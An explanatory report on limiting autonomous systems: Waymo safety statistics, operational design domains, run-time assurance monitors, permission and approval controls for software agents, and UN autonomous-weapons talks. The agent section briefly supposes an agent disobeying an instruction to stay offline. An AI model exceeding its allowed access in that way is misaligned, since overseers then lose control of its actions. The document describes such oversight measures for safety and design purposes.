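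Waymo's latest figures use methods from peer-reviewed papers, but the newest peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles. In that 2025 study, Kusano and colleagues also found the largest reduction in crashes between vehicles at junctions. Waymo reports a 96% reduction in injury crashes of this type and a 92% reduction in injury crashes with pedestrians. Waymo's own researchers did this work, so outside checks matter.

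Teoh and colleagues compared the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. Until June 2025, driverless-car companies had to report even trivial contacts to the federal regulator, while people often don't report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 736 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They kept 159, of which 64 involved Waymo cars without a human driver. Those cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a confidence interval from 60% to 75%. The researchers' judgements were subjective and the study is still a preprint, but its result agrees broadly with earlier work that used other methods.

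Their data also leave the rates of the rarest outcomes uncertain. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes during the study period, which ended in 2024. Human drivers in the same areas would have about 1.1 fatal crashes per 50 million miles on average, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have none over that distance about a third of the time. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo still hasn't driven far enough to give separate statistics for deaths.

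Some features of the service make Waymo look better in the comparison. In 31 of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues note that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe", though the average is a sensible standard for judging whether Waymo improves on present traffic.

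Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) add that many human-driven cars are old, so automatic emergency braking may explain most of Waymo's advantage. Insurance data suggest otherwise. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of the newest cars.

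Infobae reports a different objection from Phil Koopman, a car safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, who says such summaries can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. An injury rate does leave out much of what went wrong in the San Francisco power cut. The statistics make the number of Waymo's injury crashes predictable, but a fire chief can't use them to predict whether a taxi will block an engine on a particular night.

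Nobody can do the same calculation for most other companies, because they don't publish how far their driverless cars travel. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### New cities and new software

A safety record is evidence about a particular system in particular surroundings. Lorenzo Strigini, a reliability researcher quoted by Jones (2025) in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that calculations like Kalra and Paddock's assume that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Waymo regularly changes both its system and the way people use it.

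A company may know little about how safe its cars are in a new city. By the end of 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had covered only about 560,000 miles in Austin and had two crashes serious enough for Teoh and colleagues to count. That made their crash rate 3% higher than the human rate. But even if Waymo had been as safe in Austin as in its service overall, there would have been about a 16% chance of two or more such crashes over that distance. The record was too short to tell whether the cars were much safer than human drivers or no safer. The far better figures for Austin in the table come mostly from later driving.

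Insurers face the same problem when they set a price for a new area, and often use a "credibility" formula to combine local evidence with evidence from elsewhere. The local record gets a weight of *m*/(*m* + *k*), where *m* is local mileage and *k* is a number the insurer chooses, and the record from other places gets the rest. With *k* set at 5 million miles, Austin's own record would have had a weight of about 10% at the end of 2024 and 76% by March 2026.

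Choosing *k* means deciding how alike cities are, so it involves the same assumption as pooling cells in the testing grid. Waymo's similar rates in five areas give an insurer some reason to choose a high *k*. But Waymo says that the cities in its data get no significant snow, so their similarity is weak evidence about a winter in Minneapolis. Teoh and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to places where Waymo hasn't operated. The company's figures for ordinary streets also don't establish how well its cars handle motorways.

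A software update can weaken the evidence even if the system stays in the same place, as Waymo's new prediction method did when its cars began to drive past school buses. Suppose the delivery robot has made 30,000 trips without a failure, which bounds its failure rate at about 0.01%, and an update then changes its behaviour on 2% of trips. The old record still covers the other 98%, but the robot might now fail on every changed trip. If the owner can identify the changed trips, she can test 300 of them instead of repeating all 30,000 trips. If none fail, that would bound the failure rate on changed trips at 1% and the overall rate at roughly 0.03%.

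She could identify them by feeding recordings of old trips into both versions of the software and comparing their decisions. This is easier when programmers have altered one rule than when they have retrained a neural network, which may respond slightly differently in almost every situation. The recordings also can't show how pedestrians would have reacted to the new version's choices. To find that out, she would have to send the robot out again, perhaps on a few streets at first.

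## What is gained by limiting operation

The owner would need 30 million test trips to show that her robot fails on fewer than 1% of trips in each of 100,000 combinations of conditions. She can avoid most of those trips by keeping the robot out of most of the combinations.

### Shrinking the grid

Suppose she allows only three of the ten levels in each of the five dimensions of operation, such as the three shortest lengths of run and the three quietest kinds of neighbourhood. That leaves 3⁵, or 243, combinations. The table shows how much testing she would need for different numbers of levels, assuming 300 half-hour trips per combination and 100 robots working day and night.

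| Levels allowed in each dimension | Combinations | Test trips | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 30 million | 17 years |
| 8 | 32,768 | 9.8 million | 5.6 years |
| 5 | 3,125 | 937,500 | 195 days |
| 3 | 243 | 72,900 | 15 days |

Cutting each of the five dimensions by a fifth removes about two-thirds of the combinations. Cutting one dimension from ten levels to three removes 70%, and doing the same to all five removes 99.8%.

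But the limits can also rule out most of the robot's work, because the shares of trips kept in each dimension multiply too. Suppose the dimensions are independent. If every level were equally common, the 243 remaining combinations would include only about one trip in 400. If the three levels she keeps in each dimension cover 90% of trips, the robot can still make 0.9⁵, or 59%, of its trips. Limits therefore remove the least work when most of it happens in a few kinds of conditions.

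Limiting a robot's operation leaves fewer combinations of conditions to test, but it lowers the failure rate only if the robot fails more often in the excluded conditions than in the rest. For example, if the robot always fails in sleet, and sleet affects one trip in 200, a ban on driving in sleet eliminates 0.5% of trips, all of which would have failed.

### What each limit removes

**Running time.** A time limit stops faults from building up. If soldiers had restarted the Patriot battery at Dhahran every eight hours, its tracking error would have stayed below about 55 metres instead of reaching 687. A robot that never recovers from its first mistake takes about 368 wrong steps in a run of 1,000 steps, but about 49 in ten runs of 100 steps if somebody puts it back on its route between runs. Shorter runs don't reduce errors that occur at a constant rate, because ten short runs contain as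 many of them as one long run of the same total length.

A robot whose area is limited to one district never meets problems found only in other districts, and its owner can inspect everywhere it may go. New things can still appear there, such as a street market or a burst water main. Even a landmine, which never moves, has unpredictable victims, partly because it may stay active for decades.

The owner can forbid the robot to drive at night or in snow. But snow may start halfway through a trip, so the robot also needs a safe way to end the trip early.

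If the robot's task is limited to carrying letters, nobody has to decide how it should handle hot soup or medicines. Its owner still has to tell it how to behave on the way, or it may drive through flower beds to deliver them.

The robot could accept instructions only from its dispatcher, which would prevent a stranger from redirecting it. Removing sensors also reduces the number of possible readings, but it is the limit most likely to do harm because the robot may no longer be able to tell a closed door from a person.

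Limits on a robot's actions that are built into the machine work even in situations nobody foresaw. Halving a robot's top speed cuts the most kinetic energy it can bring to a collision to a quarter, even if it has mistaken a pedestrian for something else. But a slow robot can still block a doorway, and by Ashby's law of requisite variety, a robot with too few possible actions cannot deal with every obstruction.

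### Operational design domains

Companies that make driverless cars call the permitted conditions an operational design domain. SAE International, which sets engineering standards for vehicles, defines the term as the conditions in which an automated driving system is meant to work. These may include the area, type of road, weather, time of day and kind of traffic.

In 2023, California allowed Mercedes-Benz to sell cars with Drive Pilot, a system that could drive on certain motorways by day at up to 40 mph. The permit excluded city streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads. Within these limits, the system does the driving, and the person behind the wheel takes over when prompted. A car with nobody at the wheel has to end the trip safely by itself, for example by pulling over.

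The car also has to detect when it is about to leave its domain. It can use a map to tell where a motorway begins and a clock to tell when night falls, but to recognise a flood or a construction zone it needs the same perception and judgement that may be failing. A rule against entering construction zones can't stop a car that doesn't recognise one, which may be what happened when Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes.

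Waymo's restriction on motorway driving was much easier to enforce because it needed only a map, but it also kept the cars off long stretches of motorway without roadworks. When a machine detects a danger less precisely, its owner has to forbid more harmless driving to avoid that danger.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers can also let a machine use complex software that nobody has fully verified, and add a simpler program that takes over when the machine gets close to danger. This is called run-time assurance. The computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed an influential version, the Simplex architecture, in the 1990s. It has three parts:

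- A complex controller normally chooses what the machine does.
- A monitor repeatedly checks how close the machine is to a boundary that engineers have set.
- A simple backup controller, which engineers have verified, takes over if the machine gets too close.

Suppose engineers have proved that the delivery robot can stop within 1.05 metres from its top speed of 1.5 metres a second. If the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.15 metres between checks. The backup must therefore brake whenever a check finds an obstacle within 1.2 metres, the sum of those two distances. If the nearest obstacle is further away, the robot will still have room to stop at the next check.

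If the proof's assumptions about the sensor and brakes hold, this works whatever mistakes the planning software makes, so the engineers don't have to verify that software for this purpose.

On ice, the robot needs 2.55 metres to stop, so the backup would have to brake for obstacles within 2.7 metres. If the robot kept that margin all year, it might hardly move on a busy pavement. A smaller margin for dry days would make the robot more useful, but then the monitor would also have to detect ice.

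The US Air Force uses a similar arrangement on its F-16 fighters, with the pilot in place of the complex controller. Since 2014 it has fitted them with software that compares the predicted flight path with a terrain map. If a crash is imminent, the software rolls the aircraft upright and pulls it up. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, including a student who had lost consciousness. The designers made the software wait until the last moment so that it wouldn't interfere with deliberate low flying.

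Run-time assurance needs a backup action that is safe wherever the complex controller may have taken the machine. Braking is usually safe on a pavement but not halfway across a road, so the monitor should check that the robot can reach the other side before letting it cross. A backup that is safe for one machine may cause trouble when many use it at once, as happened when Waymo's cars stopped at dark traffic lights in San Francisco.

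### Limits on software agents

Developers can restrict what a software agent is able to do, how long it works and which actions need a person's approval.

An agent that answers customers' questions about parcels needs permission to read delivery records but not to change them. Similarly, a connection that could fetch files only from approved sites would have let AISI's test agents download tools without letting them open accounts or send messages.

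Permissions are most dependable when something outside the agent enforces them. For example, disconnecting the network keeps an agent off the internet even if it would misunderstand or disobey an instruction to stay off it.

A step budget stops an agent after it has taken a set number of actions, run for a set time or spent a set amount of money. With a budget of 50 messages an hour, a faulty program could send only 50 false delivery notices in that time instead of 36,000. A budget doesn't help when one action is enough to do serious damage. It may also leave a job half finished, as when an agent has cancelled a customer's old bookings but not yet made the new ones.

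Developers can require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records, paying money or publishing something. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, of which four are hard to undo. A supervisor can read four requests carefully, but if she has to approve all 200, she may start approving them without reading them. If her chance of catching a harmful action falls from 90% to 50%, five times as many harmful actions will get through.

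Someone also has to decide which actions are irreversible. Even an email that seems trivial can't be undone once the recipient has read it. The supervisor needs to see the agent's earlier actions too, in case the one she is approving would complete a harmful plan.

### Limits on autonomous weapons

Limits matter especially for weapons because the laws of war require users to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm to civilians. Users can't meet these requirements if they don't know roughly what a weapon will do.

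The ICRC argues that limits on a weapon's task, surroundings, running time and area can make the consequences of using it more predictable. But these limits don't help people understand how a learned program chooses its targets, so the ICRC expects them to reduce unpredictability only to some extent. It doubts that anyone could use autonomous weapons lawfully "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

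Kayser and Pletsch (2023), in *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, compare newer weapons with older air-defence guns such as the Goalkeeper and the Phalanx, which automatically fire at incoming missiles. They give three reasons why the older weapons raised fewer concerns:

- They stay in one position, so users know approximately where they will fire.
- Their users are beside them, and can adapt them or switch them off if the situation changes.
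- They fire at simple kinds of target, such as missiles and shells in the sky.

Navies put both guns on ships, so "one position" means that the weapon stays with its users. Weapons that travel away from their users make it harder to predict where and when an attack will happen.

A time limit on a mobile weapon also limits the area it can reach. A weapon flying at 100 kilometres an hour could reach any point within 50 kilometres in half an hour, an area of about 7,900 square kilometres. In two hours it could reach an area 16 times as large. An area limit alone, however, could still leave a weapon operating in a small area for a whole day, where it could meet civilians who arrived after its user last looked.

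Kayser and Pletsch want users to be able to limit how long a weapon operates, where it operates and what types of target it attacks, and they want a ban on weapons that don't allow this. Some existing weapons require users to set limits for each mission, while others offer ready-made modes. Kayser and Pletsch point out that having to set limits makes users think about which ones the mission needs.

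PAX campaigns for a treaty and bases its case on reasoning rather than accident data. Air-defence systems have shot down friendly aircraft, so staying in one place did not make the older weapons safe.

The 1996 protocol on mines to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons is a precedent for a legal time limit. It requires at least 90% of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days, and allows no more than one in 1,000 to still work after 120 days.

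### The UN talks

Countries have discussed broader limits on autonomous weapons under the same convention for more than a decade. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the convention's group of government experts concluded in 2023 that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations.

The group later worked on a more detailed draft. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December, would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. It also lists measures that states should take:

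- Limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical scope and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself.
- Keep weapons within a defined perimeter and use them only against military objects.
- Prevent a weapon from significantly changing its mission without human intervention.
- Make sure that people can deactivate a weapon in time, or that it can deactivate or destroy itself.

On 1 September 2026, the draft under discussion still contained restrictions on scale, type of target, time, space and number of attacks, according to Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The group adopted a non-binding final report by the end of that week. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that the final text still affirms the need for human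 control and judgement, but no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Human Rights Watch attributes the weaker text to certain states, including Russia and the United States.

The idea of predictability remained after the word was removed. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, an automatic transcript of a later meeting, quotes the group's chair as saying that people must be able to understand the weapons' anticipated effects in different circumstances.

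Several states prefer to rely on existing law. At the same meeting, Russia argued that the laws of war already apply fully, that it had heard no convincing case for further restrictions, and that each state should choose its own form of control. It also claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the report set no new legal standards and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. Türkiye also opposed basing a binding agreement on the group's work.

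In 2025, the United States objected that "human judgment and control" was a new term, not a requirement of the laws of war, and that states interpreted such terms differently. It wanted the group to spell out existing legal requirements and practical ways to meet them, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. By September 2026, it was seeking flexibility on how people exercise judgment, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

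These objections are mainly about who should set the limits and whether they should bind states. They do not show that limits fail to make weapons more predictable. A practical argument for flexibility is that a two-hour limit might be too strict for a drone hunting mines in an empty sea and far too lax for an armed drone above a city. But if each state sets its own limits, other states will find it harder to check compliance. Austria warned that many different national approaches could undermine the law.

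The convention's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, as AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots, no firm* (2026) reports. Seven countries had proposed negotiating stronger rules, but any of the convention's 128 parties can block a decision. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate". About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

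The experts will also recommend whether the new instrument should be binding. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC wants such a treaty to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Until countries agree on new rules, the existing laws of war still apply, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

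### When limits fail or cost too much

A limit has little effect if users don't know exactly what it is, as with the Patriot warning that gave no number of hours. Users may also ignore a limit that the machine doesn't enforce. On 1 March 2019, a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Tesla had not designed Autopilot for roads with crossing traffic, but drivers could switch it on there. The NTSB named Tesla's failure to restrict the system to suitable conditions as a contributing factor.

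A system can still fail within its limits, even if they are perfectly enforced. Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses on streets where the company had chosen to operate. In the reduced grid, 300 trips without a failure in one combination are still consistent with a failure rate of about 1%. If most of the robots' work falls within that combination, a fleet making 1,000 trips a day could fail about ten times a day.

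Strict limits can also tempt people to get round them. If the robot won't leave the depot in light drizzle, a dispatcher with late parcels may cover its rain sensor. The robot would then be working in untested conditions without the sensor meant to detect them.

People who can't use a machine may turn to something more dangerous. By Waymo's figures, its taxis had 0.7 injury crashes per million miles on ordinary streets through March 2026, while human drivers would have had about 3.9. A restriction that moved a million miles of such trips from the taxis to average human drivers would add about three injury crashes. A restriction on driving in floods could still prevent injuries overall if the taxis handle floods worse than people do.
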